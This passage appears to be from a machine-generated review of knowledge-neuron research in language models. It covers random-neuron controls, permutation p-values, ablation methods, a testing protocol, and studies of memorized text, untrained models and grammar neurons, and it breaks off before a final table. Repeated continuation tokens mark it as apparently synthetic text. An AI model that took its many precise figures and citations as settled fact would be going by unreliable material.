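Comparing against a single random set can also be misleading. In most of the models, suppressing random neurons did little, but in a small DeepSeek model it raised perplexity on web text from 69 to 501, almost as much as suppressing the keystone neurons did (521). In Qwen3-8B, suppressing a random set of 126 neurons lowered the mathematics score from 94.2% to 63.8%. Ji and colleagues give one figure per model, without a range, so we can't tell whether the draws were unlucky or the models are unusually fragile.

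### How many random sets are enough?

With many random sets, the experimenter can ask how often chance alone does as well as the selected neurons. If m is the number of random sets and b is the number whose effect is at least as large as that of the selected set, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

If the selected set were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in a ranking with the m random sets, so its chance of finishing in the top b + 1 places would be (b + 1)/(m + 1). The p-value therefore can't fall below 1/101 (0.0099) with 100 random sets, or 1/321 (0.0031) with 320.

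Many researchers use b/m instead, which gives zero when the selected set has a larger effect than every random one. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why this is dangerous when there are many tests. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if none has a real effect. No correction for multiple tests can remove them, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

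Suppose each of the 27,738 facts in Dai and colleagues' dataset were tested against 100 random sets. Even if the selected "knowledge neurons" were no better than random ones, they would change the prediction more than every random set for about 275 facts by luck.

A simple correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For the smallest possible corrected p-value to be at or below 0.05, an experimenter who tests k facts needs at least 20k − 1 random sets per fact. That's 19 sets for a single fact, but more than 550,000 per fact when testing all 27,738 facts. Testing the average effect over all facts is more practical. In each draw, the experimenter picks a random set for each fact and averages the effects, so a few hundred draws give one p-value for the whole dataset.

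#### Long tails

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, used both approaches on a code model with 147,456 MLP neurons. Wilam studied elements of Python, such as `for` loops, rather than facts. For each element, Wilam selected the 5% of neurons whose activations responded most to its grammatical role, as opposed to the same word in a comment or a name. This selection doesn't use the model's predictions, so it avoids the circularity of attribution scores.

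Wilam then suppressed the neurons for 16 elements and measured the model's loss at positions where the grammar determines the next token. By the end of training, suppressing the selected neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than the average for 200 random sets of the same size, which makes the correct token about a third less likely than under random suppression. The selected neurons raised the loss more than the random average for 14 of the 16 elements. If each outcome were a coin toss, 14 or more would occur about 0.2% of the time.

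The results for individual elements are less impressive. Only 8 of the 16 selected sets beat all 320 random sets. All eight remained significant after Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. But they passed the 0.05 threshold only narrowly, because the smallest possible p-value with 320 random sets is 1/321, which becomes 0.0498 when multiplied by 16. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible corrected p-value would have been 0.16, so none could have passed.

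The random sets also had a long tail. Most did little harm, but a few happened to include neurons that the model relies on heavily, and those did a lot of harm. The standard deviation kept growing as Wilam drew more sets, so it was useless as a unit of measurement.

Suppose 98 of 100 random sets raise the loss by 0.01 and the other two raise it by 5. The average increase is 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.70. A selected set that raises the loss by 1 looks unremarkable at only 1.3 standard deviations above the average, even though its effect is larger than that of 98 random sets. Ranking all 101 sets, including the selected one, puts it third, so p = 3/101, or about 0.03. The rank is the better guide in this case, but the experimenter should also report the largest random effects, because they show that neurons with no known link to the fact can do more damage than the selected ones.

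Keystone neurons may be one source of such tails. A random set of 90 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about a 1 in 150 chance of including at least one of the 90 keystone neurons. Such a set is unlikely to appear among ten random sets but likely to appear among 320.

#### A hundred sets of entropy neurons

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) used 100 random sets of neurons to study "entropy neurons", which are MLP neurons that change how confident a model is without much affecting which words it ranks highest. The study gave models a false statement and asked them to complete a repeat of it, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of ___". A model can either copy "Italy" or answer "France" from memory.

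Tighidet and colleagues picked 12 of the 8,192 neurons in the last layer of Phi-1.5, a small model. They used only the weights to pick them, so testing the neurons on these prompts isn't circular. They then fixed the neurons at their average activations and counted how many answers switched between copying, memory and anything else. For the control, they did the same with 100 sets of 12 other neurons.

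The entropy neurons ranked at the 99th percentile of the random sets in Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, and at the 98th in GPT-2. In Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B, they ranked at about the 92nd and 91st (p-values of roughly 0.08 to 0.10). The evidence is therefore decent for the first three models and weak for the other two.

A high rank doesn't imply a large effect. Only 1% of the answers switched in Phi-1.5 and 0.5% in Llama-3-8B. Random sets of 12 neurons hardly ever change anything, so a set can rank near the top by changing very little. A study that reports only the percentile leaves out the share of answers that switched, which is more useful.

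### Zero, mean or counterfactual?

Setting an activation to zero has two common alternatives. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over some reference texts. Counterfactual replacement replaces it with the neuron's activation on a similar prompt that has a different answer, such as "The capital of Azerbaijan is ___".

These interventions remove different parts of an activation, which consists of a usual level plus whatever the current prompt adds. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads, zeroing removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only what the prompt adds. Counterfactual replacement keeps the part of the activation that the original and counterfactual prompts share.

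The table, calculated from the average activations that Dai and colleagues report, shows how much this could matter on texts that express a fact.

| Replacement value | Change in the most active neurons | Change in the knowledge neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.47 | −0.49 |
| Average on random texts | −0.23 | −0.50 |

With zeroing, the most active neurons lose far more activation than the knowledge neurons, but with mean ablation they lose less than half as much. If a random set happens to include always-active neurons, switching from zeroing to mean ablation could therefore make its effect on predictions much smaller. That would widen the gap between selected and random neurons without any change in the selected ones.

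Conclusions have shifted in this way in several studies. Tighidet and colleagues tried five replacement values. In Llama-3-8B, the entropy neurons ranked at the 99th percentile with the mean, the 84th with the median and the 60.5th with the most common activation. At the 60.5th percentile, they were barely distinguishable from random neurons. With an unusually high activation, they ranked at the 99th again, but this time 99.5% of the answers switched.

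*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the kind of input used to find them. When the replacement activations came from other inputs, they worked slightly better in every model. With mean ablation, the difference was no longer significant in any model. With zeroing, it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation barely distinguished two groups of attention heads, because removing either one lowered the score from about 60 to about 50.

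Large effects seem to hold regardless of the replacement value. Fixing Llama's keystone neurons at their average activations still reduced every score to zero. Han and colleagues mainly used counterfactual replacement and found similar results with the other two methods, while Li and Subramani mainly used zeroing and reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. So the replacement value probably matters little when selected neurons have a much larger effect than random ones, but it may decide the result when the difference is small.

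Researchers don't agree on the best default. Zeroing may create states unlike any in training, which is a reason to prefer the alternatives. But *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that score the quality of other models' answers, used zeroing because mean ablation of neurons gave more variable results.

Counterfactual replacement best fits the claim that knowledge neurons store particular facts. Replacing activations from the Irish prompt with those from the Azerbaijani prompt keeps any general signal that a capital city should fill the blank, but removes what is specific to Ireland. Suppose the two neurons that Dai and colleagues found for both Dublin and Baku are equally active on both prompts. Then the replacement won't change them, and the claim that they store Ireland's capital will fail, even if zeroing them considerably lowers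 the probability of "Dublin".

Whichever value the experimenter chooses, it has to be the same kind for the selected and the random neurons.

### A protocol for testing knowledge neurons

A proper control isn't expensive. Testing 320 random sets on three held-out prompts takes 960 runs of the model per fact, and none of them requires gradients, unlike the 2,160 or so backward passes behind the attribution scores. The following steps would suit most claims about knowledge neurons:

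1. **Split the prompts.** Select the neurons with about two-thirds of a fact's paraphrases and test them on the rest. Choose the thresholds, the replacement value and the outcome measure before looking at the test prompts.
2. **Draw two kinds of random set.** Draw one kind uniformly from all MLP neurons. Match the other to the selected neurons by layer, activation and weight norm.
3. **Borrow neurons from other facts.** Test the neurons selected for another fact with the same relation and for an unrelated fact, and leave any shared neurons in.
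4. **Draw enough sets.** Use at least 20k − 1 random sets to test k facts separately, or a few hundred to test the average over all facts.
5. **Report the whole comparison.** Give the p-value from the (b + 1)/(m + 1) formula, the median and largest random effects, and how often the model's top answer changed.
6. **Change the intervention.** Repeat the test with mean and counterfactual replacement, and amplify the neurons as well as suppressing them.
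7. **Find the exchange rate.** Enlarge the random sets until they have the same effect as the selected neurons, and report how many neurons that takes.

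## Do selected neurons change factual predictions more than random ones?

In almost every published comparison, suppressing selected neurons changes a model's predictions more than suppressing random ones, usually by a wide margin. But suppressing random neurons tends to have little effect, and suppressing selected ones often also damages outputs unrelated to the target. Only a few of these studies test individual facts, as Dai and colleagues did. In one experiment, untrained models also had neurons that met common criteria for knowledge neurons, although these models can't have learned any facts.

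### Five selection methods against random neurons

In 2023, Chang and colleagues compared five ways of selecting MLP neurons in the older open model families GPT-2 and Pythia. Integrated gradients and a ranking by activation came from earlier work. Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and measures the damage. Slimming and Hard Concrete come from network pruning, which removes parts a network can do without. They learn a multiplier between 0 and 1 for every neuron, to turn off as many neurons as possible while the model can still reproduce one particular text. For the control, Chang and colleagues drew the same number of random neurons from each layer.

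#### New text in a known location

Researchers usually don't know where a model stores a piece of text, so they can't check whether a selection method has found the right neurons. Chang and colleagues solved this by choosing the location themselves. They used 156 sentences that were too recent to be in the models' training data, each defining something that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked 0.1% or 1% of a model's value vectors at random and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested whether each method could identify the neurons whose value vectors they had trained.

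All five methods did far better than chance. In Pythia-6.9B, the largest model, 0.1% of the neurons were correct, and integrated gradients could select 0.1% of all neurons. It found 29.3% of the correct ones, about 300 times the 0.1% found by random guessing. Hard Concrete found 46.4%, Slimming 48.5%, and even a simple ranking by activation found 34.0%. In the smallest GPT-2 model, however, the activation ranking found only 11.1%, compared with 53.5% for integrated gradients.

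A good method can score low on this test. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that training may have changed some vectors that the model doesn't need for the sentence, and such a method might leave those out.

#### Erasing memorized text

The second test used passages that the models had memorized during their original training. Given the first 32 tokens of such a passage, a Pythia model could reproduce the next 48 almost word for word. Chang and colleagues selected neurons for one passage at a time, suppressed them, and counted how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. With the same neurons suppressed, they also counted correct predictions on the other memorized passages, which the model should still have remembered.

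The table shows the results for Pythia-6.9B after suppressing 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the first. The model's perplexity on ordinary text was 5.24 before the intervention.

| Neurons suppressed | Fall in recall of the target text | Fall in recall of other memorized texts | Rise in perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 points | 14.7 points | 0.52 |
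| Slimming | 48.7 points | 11.3 points | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 points | 4.9 points | 0.37 |
| Highest activation | 26.8 points | 8.1 points | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.02 |

Zero-Out is missing because it took 8.5 hours to score the neurons for a single text in this model. Integrated gradients took 43 minutes, and Hard Concrete took about one minute.

Suppressing the neurons selected by integrated gradients also lowered recall of the other texts by 4.9 points, about 25 times as much as suppressing random neurons. The selected neurons would therefore have had a larger effect than random ones even if a researcher had accidentally tested them on the wrong text. A larger effect than random neurons, as in the first column, is evidence that the selected neurons are influential, but not that they are specific to the target text.

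The selected neurons are somewhat specific to the target text, since every method lowered recall of that text more than recall of the others. With the same number of neurons selected, the fall in recall was 6.6 times as large for the target as for other texts under integrated gradients, and 3.9 times as large under Hard Concrete. But this comparison does not match the methods by their effect on the target. With only 0.1% of the neurons, Hard Concrete lowered recall of the target by 29.2 points and of other texts by 3.8. Its effect on the target was nearly as large as that of integrated gradients with 0.5% of the neurons, and it harmed other texts slightly less. In Pythia-2.8B, however, integrated gradients was more precise even when the effects on the target were similar.

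The damage to other texts was uneven. Chang and colleagues sorted the texts memorized by GPT2-XL into categories and found that suppressing the neurons for one mailing address also harmed recall of other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible also interfered with one another, and the methods had trouble separating the order of the zodiac signs from the order of the planets. The methods may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts, in which case no method could separate them. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

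It's also unclear how far these results apply to facts. Chang and colleagues distinguish memorized text, which a model reproduces word for word, from knowledge, which appears in many contexts and can be paraphrased. A memorized passage has only one wording, so they had no paraphrases to test on and used the same text to select and test the neurons. Their sets were also much larger, at about 1,500 neurons in GPT2-XL (0.5% of those in 47 layers), compared with about four per fact in Dai and colleagues' work on BERT.

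### Tests on factual prompts

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, ran a comparison much closer to the original experiment. They tested GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 27,610 facts from ParaRel. For each prompt, they suppressed or amplified the neurons selected for it and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. They then did the same with an equal number of random neurons, which they call the "Unrelated" set. An earlier version of the paper had no random set.

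The neurons selected for a prompt had a substantial effect on its answer in all three models. Chen and colleagues show the results in bar charts with a scale up to 60%, but they give no separate figure for random neurons in their discussion. They report that, for many facts, all of the comparison sets changed the answer considerably less than the selected neurons did.

The other comparison sets are more informative than the random one because they contain neurons selected for paraphrases of the same prompt. Testing these neurons on the original prompt shows whether their effect carries over to wording that wasn't used to select them. If the neurons were tied to the fact rather than its wording, they should change the prediction about as much as neurons selected for the original prompt. They had considerably less effect for facts whose paraphrases share few neurons, which make up 77% of facts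 in Llama-3-8B by the study's main threshold. For these facts, much of the advantage over random neurons seems to come from the prompt's wording, or from selecting and testing neurons on the same prompt.

The sets differ in size, however, which makes them harder to compare. One combines the neurons of all the other paraphrases and can be several times as large as the prompt's own set. Another contains only the neurons that all the other paraphrases share, which may be very few. The random set matches only the size of the prompt's own set, so it isn't a fair control for either. Chen and colleagues also don't describe matching the random neurons by layer or activation, or drawing several random sets per prompt. A single draw per prompt gives a reliable average over thousands of facts, but it can't support a claim about any one fact.

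#### Neurons for relations and for entities

Even if few neurons are specific to a whole fact, some may be specific to part of one. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons that matter for a relation, such as "capital of", regardless of the country. The study selected 3,000 neurons per relation in models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, set them to zero, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing 3,000 random neurons. Zeroing the selected neurons notably reduced accuracy for most relations, including on a separate evaluation set, but some facts with the same relation were much more sensitive than others. Some drops became noticeable only after the study suppressed more than 3,000 neurons.

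*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched for neurons that respond to one entity instead. It ranked MLP neurons by how consistently they were active across varied prompts about that entity. The ranking doesn't use the model's answers, so it isn't circular. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing a single neuron stopped the model from recalling facts about the matching entity but didn't affect its recall about other entities. For most entities, activating one neuron was enough for the model to recall correct facts about the entity even when the prompt didn't mention it.

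Because the effect was specific to the matching entity, the result is some of the best evidence that very small groups of neurons can matter for factual recall. The effect was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, though, and varied across the model families in the study.

A neuron for Ireland would presumably affect predictions about Ireland's language and currency as well as its capital, so it isn't a knowledge neuron in the original sense. A model might combine neurons for "Ireland" with neurons for "capital of" to predict "Dublin" without a neuron for that particular fact. The neurons' locations are at least compatible with this idea, since the entity neurons are mostly in early layers, while the two neurons that Dai and colleagues selected for Ireland's capital are in layers 9 and 10 of BERT's 12.

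### Seven recent models

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared selected and random neurons in seven recent open models on seven tasks: three sets of legal questions, mathematics, medical exam questions, physical common sense and translation. These tasks require reasoning as well as knowledge, so the study tests whether selected neurons matter for a type of question rather than for an individual fact.

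Onami and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to that activation. This approximates integrated gradients but needs only one backward pass per example. They selected the top 0.5% of neurons, including neurons in the attention modules, and suppressed them on questions they hadn't used for the selection. The control was an equal number of neurons drawn uniformly at random from the whole model, without matching by layer. They also describe amplifying the control neurons, but report results only for suppression.

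The table shows accuracy on the medical questions, which are the closest to a test of factual knowledge. The last column gives the number of selected neurons that were in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks.

| Model | Intact | Selected neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed | Neurons in each set | Shared by all seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.2% | 0.3% | 69.4% | 5,529 | 316 |
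| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 0.5% | 76.9% | 8,396 | 474 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.3% | 0.2% | 58.1% | 9,338 | 1,310 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 30.3% | 0% | 19.5% | 4,945 | 359 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1,305 | 0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 35.8% | 0.8% | 34.4% | 5,488 | 1,078 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9% | 0.02% | 50.4% | 5,570 | 2,055 |

Accuracy was lower with the selected neurons suppressed than with the random ones suppressed in all 49 combinations of model and task. The test questions were new, so the difference can't come from selecting and testing neurons on the same examples.

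Suppressing random neurons changed accuracy by more than 10 percentage points in 20 of the 49 combinations in Onami and colleagues' results, although they write that it leaves performance "almost identical to the baseline". Accuracy rose in 13 of those 20 cases and fell in 7. On a set of Swiss legal questions, it fell from 35.0% to 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 14.2% to 43.6% in Qwen3-8B.

Some of these changes probably have little to do with knowledge. GPT-OSS-20B scored 11.2% on the common-sense questions before any intervention, well below the 50% or so expected from guessing between the two options, so it probably often failed to answer in the expected format. Suppressing random neurons raised its score to 38.9%, and even suppressing the selected neurons raised it to 23.1%.

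Chance may also affect the results. Onami and colleagues give one figure for each random condition, without a range. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random set of 5,570 neurons has roughly a one-in-three chance of containing at least one of the 90 keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues found, so a second random set might do much more or much less damage than the first.

#### How specific were the selected neurons?

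In Gemma-3, Gemma-4 and GPT-OSS, suppressing the neurons for one task mostly did not affect the other tasks. In the two Qwen models, it lowered accuracy on nearly every task almost to zero. Suppressing most of the sets of task neurons in Llama and Olmo had the same effect, although the neurons for mathematics were specific to mathematics.

Onami and colleagues then repeated the test but excluded the neurons selected for all seven tasks. In Qwen3-8B, this excluded 316 of 5,529 neurons. Accuracy in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo models now fell mainly on the task for which the neurons were selected. A small general-purpose group had therefore caused much of the damage to other tasks.

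Suppressing the 100 highest-scoring neurons generally did little, but accuracy dropped sharply somewhere between 100 and 1,000 neurons. In Gemma-3 and Llama, the decline started earlier, between 10 and 100. Suppressing sets of about four neurons, like those Dai and colleagues selected for single facts, would probably have had no visible effect on most of these tasks.

### What a larger effect can hide

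Selected neurons can have a larger effect than random ones, but in the wrong direction. *Darkness Visible* reports that suppressing the selected neurons raised the correct answer's probability on average. The probability rose on 17 of the 20 prompts and fell on only one, so the average wasn't due to a few odd prompts. If the experimenters had measured only the size of the change, these neurons would have looked like excellent knowledge neurons.

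The same paper shows how a random baseline can exaggerate a result. It identifies 27 "routing" neurons in the layer, which help determine whether the model predicts a common function word. On average, 7.3 of them were among a prompt's 20 highest-scoring neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance, a fortyfold difference. But routing neurons strongly influence the output, and the attribution method is designed to find neurons that do. The paper notes that the difference would be smaller in a comparison with equally influential neurons.

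Comparing selected neurons with many random sets can show that the selected ones are nothing unusual. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) used neurons to detect false answers rather than to change them, and compared each selected set with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons in every layer. On TriviaQA questions, the selected neurons beat the random average in all three models at every set size from 4 to 256. In another test, Qwen's selected neurons never beat the random average and mostly stayed within one standard deviation of it. Mistral's beat it in sets of up to 64 neurons, and Llama's beat it slightly in sets of up to 128. Larger random sets probably did as well because many neurons carry some of the same information.

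A neuron's activation can help predict whether an answer is false even if suppressing the neuron wouldn't change that answer, so these results don't show how much suppressing random neurons would affect a model's answers.

### Knowledge neurons in untrained models

A random-neuron control compares neurons within one model, so it can't show whether the selected neurons would stand out without training. Ariyama (2024), in *On the Formation of Knowledge Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested this by applying the method of Dai and colleagues to models at different stages of training, including step 0, when all the weights are still random.

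Ariyama's master's thesis used a public reproduction of BERT and three small Pythia models, with 70 to 410 million parameters. Instead of facts with a head, relation and tail, it used words that complete several sentences, such as "baseball" in "___ is considered the national sport of Cuba". The selection used the score threshold of Dai and colleagues and kept neurons that recurred in at least half of a word's sentences. Ariyama then applied two criteria, based on the work of Dai and colleagues:

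1. Suppressing the neurons lowers the probability of the correct word in sentences where that word is the answer.
2. The same suppression leaves the probability of the correct word unchanged in sentences with a different answer.

For amplification, the first criterion requires the probability to rise instead. Ariyama also repeated the suppression test using activations from an unrelated sentence about a key instead of setting activations to zero, in case zero was an unnatural value.

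In the fully trained BERT, the selected neurons met both criteria. Suppressing them most often lowered the probability of the target word by 50% to 75%, while the probabilities of other answers hardly changed. But the pattern was already nearly the same after 20,000 training steps, 1% of the total. In the Pythia models, selected neurons met the criteria at step 0 and early in training, then largely stopped meeting them. By the end of training, suppressing them in the smallest Pythia model also made other answers less likely. If the criteria measured stored knowledge, the selected neurons should have failed them at first and met them later in training.

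#### Why random weights can pass

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. An MLP neuron's direct contribution to the logit of a word is its activation times the match between its value vector and the word's output vector:

contribution = mᵢ × (vᵢ · e)

Here e is the vector the model uses to score the word. In an untrained model, both vectors are random, so each neuron by chance makes some words slightly more likely and others slightly less likely.

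Suppose these contributions follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s, and the method selects the 300 neurons with the largest contributions to "cat" out of BERT's 36,864. Ignoring any effects through later layers:

| Intervention | Typical change in logit |
|---|---|
| Suppress the selected neurons, effect on "cat" | −820s |
| Suppress 300 random neurons, effect on "cat" | ±17s |
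| Suppress the selected neurons, effect on an unrelated word | ±17s |

The 300 selected neurons contribute about 2.7s each, or roughly 820s in total. The contributions of 300 random neurons mostly cancel out, so their sum is typically √300 × s, or about 17s. The selected neurons' contributions to a word that played no part in the selection also mostly cancel out, leaving a sum of similar size. So even in a model that has learned nothing, the selected neurons contribute almost 50 times as much to "cat" as random neurons do, and they look specific to that word.

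New sentences wouldn't necessarily expose the problem, because the value vectors and the word's output vector don't change with the sentence. The selected neurons will keep making "cat" more likely as long as their activations are similar. Held-out paraphrases protect against chance effects tied to one prompt, but a fixed connection between a neuron and a word can persist across them.

#### What the untrained result implies

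Ariyama suggests that "word neurons" would be a more accurate name for the neurons the method finds. The second criterion doesn't distinguish word neurons from knowledge neurons, because it uses sentences with different answers. A neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" everywhere would pass it. A better test would use a different fact with the same answer, such as James Joyce's place of birth. If suppressing the neurons for Ireland's capital lowers the probability of "Dublin" just as much in that sentence, they are connected to the word rather than the fact.

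Training did change how many neurons the method selected. It selected several hundred per word in the untrained BERT, but only a dozen or so after training began. Ariyama interprets this as a sign that training concentrates the influence on a word in fewer neurons. Perhaps for this reason, the untrained BERT's results also looked different from those of the later stages, so the clearest evidence from untrained models comes from Pythia.

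Relative change also makes effects in untrained models look larger than they are. With random weights, BERT gives each of its roughly 30,000 vocabulary entries a probability of around 0.003%, so even a 50% fall makes no difference to its answer. Untrained models would almost never pass if the test included only prompts the model already answers correctly.

Ariyama also tracked the neurons for the word "Japan" through BERT's training. One of them first qualified after 300,000 steps, dropped out, and qualified again from 1,000,000 steps onward. Others qualified only at the last stage tested, after 2,000,000 steps. This would be surprising if each neuron gradually built up a memory, although a model could move information between neurons as it learns.

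An untrained copy of the model would usefully supplement a random-neuron control. The experimenter would run the same selection on the untrained weights, suppress the same number of neurons, and compare how far the correct answer's logit falls in each model. Logits are better here than relative changes in probability because the two models start from very different probabilities.

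## Do neurons found this way also govern grammar and word patterns?

Dai and colleagues' method finds neurons for grammar as well as for facts. Niu and colleagues used it to study how BERT chooses between words such as "this" and "these", and found one neuron linked to singular words and another to plural ones. They concluded that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", meaning patterns in how words appear together, and that these don't amount to knowledge.

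The experiments show that one method can find both kinds of neuron. Niu and colleagues didn't test whether the same neurons serve both a fact and a grammatical rule.

### Searching for grammar neurons

Grammar is more practical to study this way than facts because a grammatical choice often has exactly one wrong alternative, whereas many wrong answers could replace "Ottawa" as Canada's capital. Linguists call two sentences that differ only in such a choice a minimal pair, as in "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses".

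Niu and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of this type from BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs. The pairs contain 283 combinations of "this", "that", "these" or "those" with a noun. For each combination, they inserted the two words into all 1,000 sentences and blanked out the word before the noun. They then scored BERT's neurons and applied the same thresholds as Dai and colleagues, adjusting the cutoff until 2 to 5 neurons remained.

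The table shows how often the search selected four of the neurons, as a share of the combinations with each word.

| Neuron | this | that | these | those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, no. 1,094 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 10, no. 2,096 | 88% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer 11, no. 1,835 | 92% | 90% | 3% | 0% |
| Layer 11, no. 2,686 | 0% | 85% | 0% | 4% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. For neuron 2,096, the main text gives 93% for "this" and 75% for "that", without explaining the difference.

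Neuron 1,094 seems to have a real link to plural words, because the search selected it for every plural combination and for no singular one. The search adjusts its cutoff until a few neurons remain, so it will find some for almost any prediction, but nothing in the procedure forces it to select the same neuron so consistently.

The results for singular words are less clear. Niu and colleagues call neuron 2,096 the singular neuron, although the appendix shows that the search selected neuron 1,835 more often. They excluded 1,835 because it was very strong in the few "these" combinations where it appeared, and because suppressing it didn't affect singular and plural words in the expected way. Neuron 2,686 seems to be linked to the word "that" rather than to singular words in general.

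### What happens when the neurons are suppressed?

Niu and colleagues set each number neuron to zero and measured the probability of about 22 words that can come before a noun. They divided each change in probability by the smaller of the before and after values, so halving a probability counts as −100% and doubling it as +100%. This makes rises and falls easier to compare than ordinary relative change does.

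Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of every plural word tested, including "two", "both" and "several". It raised the probability of most singular words, such as "one" and "every", and had little effect on most words that go with either singular or plural nouns. The search had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those", so the effect extended to words not used to find the neuron. Suppressing the singular neuron had a weaker and roughly opposite effect.

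Suppressing the neuron raised the probabilities of singular words by a larger percentage than those of neutral words, which suggests that the neuron also lowers the probability of singular words when it is active. Some increase is expected because probabilities must add up to 1, so other words gain when plural words lose. But if suppression acted only on plural words, all other words would rise by the same percentage.

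Niu and colleagues tested whether probabilities before and after suppression differed significantly. They didn't suppress random neurons in the main experiments or the appendices, so a significant change shows that a neuron has an effect, but not that the effect is larger than a random neuron's. For the other grammatical patterns, they also kept neurons after checking by hand whether suppressing them changed the model's behavior, so the effects of those neurons partly reflect that selection.

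Because there is only one neuron to compare, it could be tested against every other neuron in its layer instead of a random sample. Layer 9 has 3,072 MLP neurons, so suppressing each one in turn on 100 prompts would take about 307,000 runs of BERT, which is little computation for a model of this size. The results would show how many other neurons in the layer, when suppressed, make plural words less likely and singular ones more likely by as much as neuron 1,094 does.

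#### Few choices changed

Suppression rarely made BERT choose the ungrammatical word. On the basic sentences, it lowered the share of pairs in which BERT preferred the correct word from 100% to 94.8%. For three variants with adjectives or irregular nouns, the share fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points.

Even a large relative change leaves the choice the same if the correct word starts out far more likely than the wrong one.

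Niu and colleagues infer that the neurons concentrate a lot of information but that the rest of the model determines the final choice. They make the same argument about facts, where edits to knowledge neurons often fail to produce the intended answer. Their results are good evidence against the idea that one or two neurons control agreement. They are weaker evidence that the neurons store nothing, since the model could hold the same information in several places. Changing 5% of choices may also be a large effect for one neuron out of 36,864, but only a comparison with other neurons could show whether it is.

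### Is it grammar or word frequency?

Niu and colleagues' main evidence for token patterns comes from words like "scattered". English grammar allows "scattered" with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but people use it more often with plurals. Suppressing the plural neuron significantly lowered the probability of "scattered". "Any", "all" and "unified" also changed in line with the nouns they usually accompany, though less strongly. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect how often words occur together, which overlaps only partly with the rules of grammar.

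The "scattered" result doesn't rule out that neuron 1,094 represents whether the noun is plural. A good predictor would use that information for every word whose probability depends on it, including "scattered", which is more likely with a plural noun. Suppressing the neuron would then lower the probability of both "these" and "scattered", as it did.

A better test would use sentences in which the grammatical rule and the word frequencies disagree. For example, "rioting" is singular but often occurs with "scattered". If the neuron is active before "rioting", it probably tracks which words occur together. If it is active before "riots" but not before "rioting", it probably tracks grammatical number.

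#### The missing word matters

The neuron lists in the appendices more strongly support the token-pattern view. Niu and colleagues also searched for neurons using sentences that are missing the noun instead of the word before it, such as "Craig explored that grocery ___", with the options "store" and "stores". The noun and "that" must still agree in number, but neither neuron 1,094 nor neuron 2,096 is on BERT's lists for any of the four sentence types with a missing noun.

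Other neurons appear on the lists for plural nouns instead. Neuron 1,178 in layer 10 is on all four. It also appears under a second rule, subject-verb agreement, when the missing word is a plural subject. Neuron 1,094 appears under only one half of a single rule. Both neurons seem to be tied more to the type of word BERT has to produce than to the rule it has to follow.

In Llama-2-7B, neuron 5,279 in layer 30 is on the lists for singular nouns, singular pronouns such as "himself", and *plural* verbs. This combination makes more sense as a spelling pattern than as grammar, because regular singular nouns ("store"), plural verbs ("clean") and "himself" all lack the final "s" of their alternatives ("stores", "cleans" and "themselves"). The neuron is not on the lists for irregular singular nouns such as "mouse", whose plural "mice" doesn't end in "s" either.

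A preference for words without a final "s" would therefore fit most of the pattern, but it wouldn't explain why the neuron is also on the list for choosing "himself" over "herself". Niu and colleagues didn't test the spelling explanation. An experimenter could test it by suppressing the neuron and measuring the effect on words where an "s" has nothing to do with number.

### Do facts and grammar share neurons?

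Niu and colleagues argue that facts and grammar may depend on the same mechanism, partly because the neurons for both are mostly in BERT's top layers. This location contradicts an older view that language models process grammar in lower layers than meaning. But each layer has thousands of neurons, so two groups can be in the same layer without sharing any neurons. The method may also favor the top layers, since it scores neurons by their effect on the output and the top layers are closest to it.

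Their second argument is that facts and grammar are about equally localized. To measure this without choosing a threshold, they treat the attribution scores of all neurons on one prompt as a vector, scale each vector to length 1, and calculate how similar the vectors of the n prompts are:

R² = (σ₁² − 1)/(n − 1)

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix formed by the vectors. It is high when the vectors all point in nearly the same direction. R² is 1 if the score patterns are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For two prompts, R² equals the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

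The next table shows averages of the values in the paper's appendix, with the range in brackets. It covers 34 factual relations and agreement between nouns and words such as "this" (eight sentence types for BERT and four for the other models).

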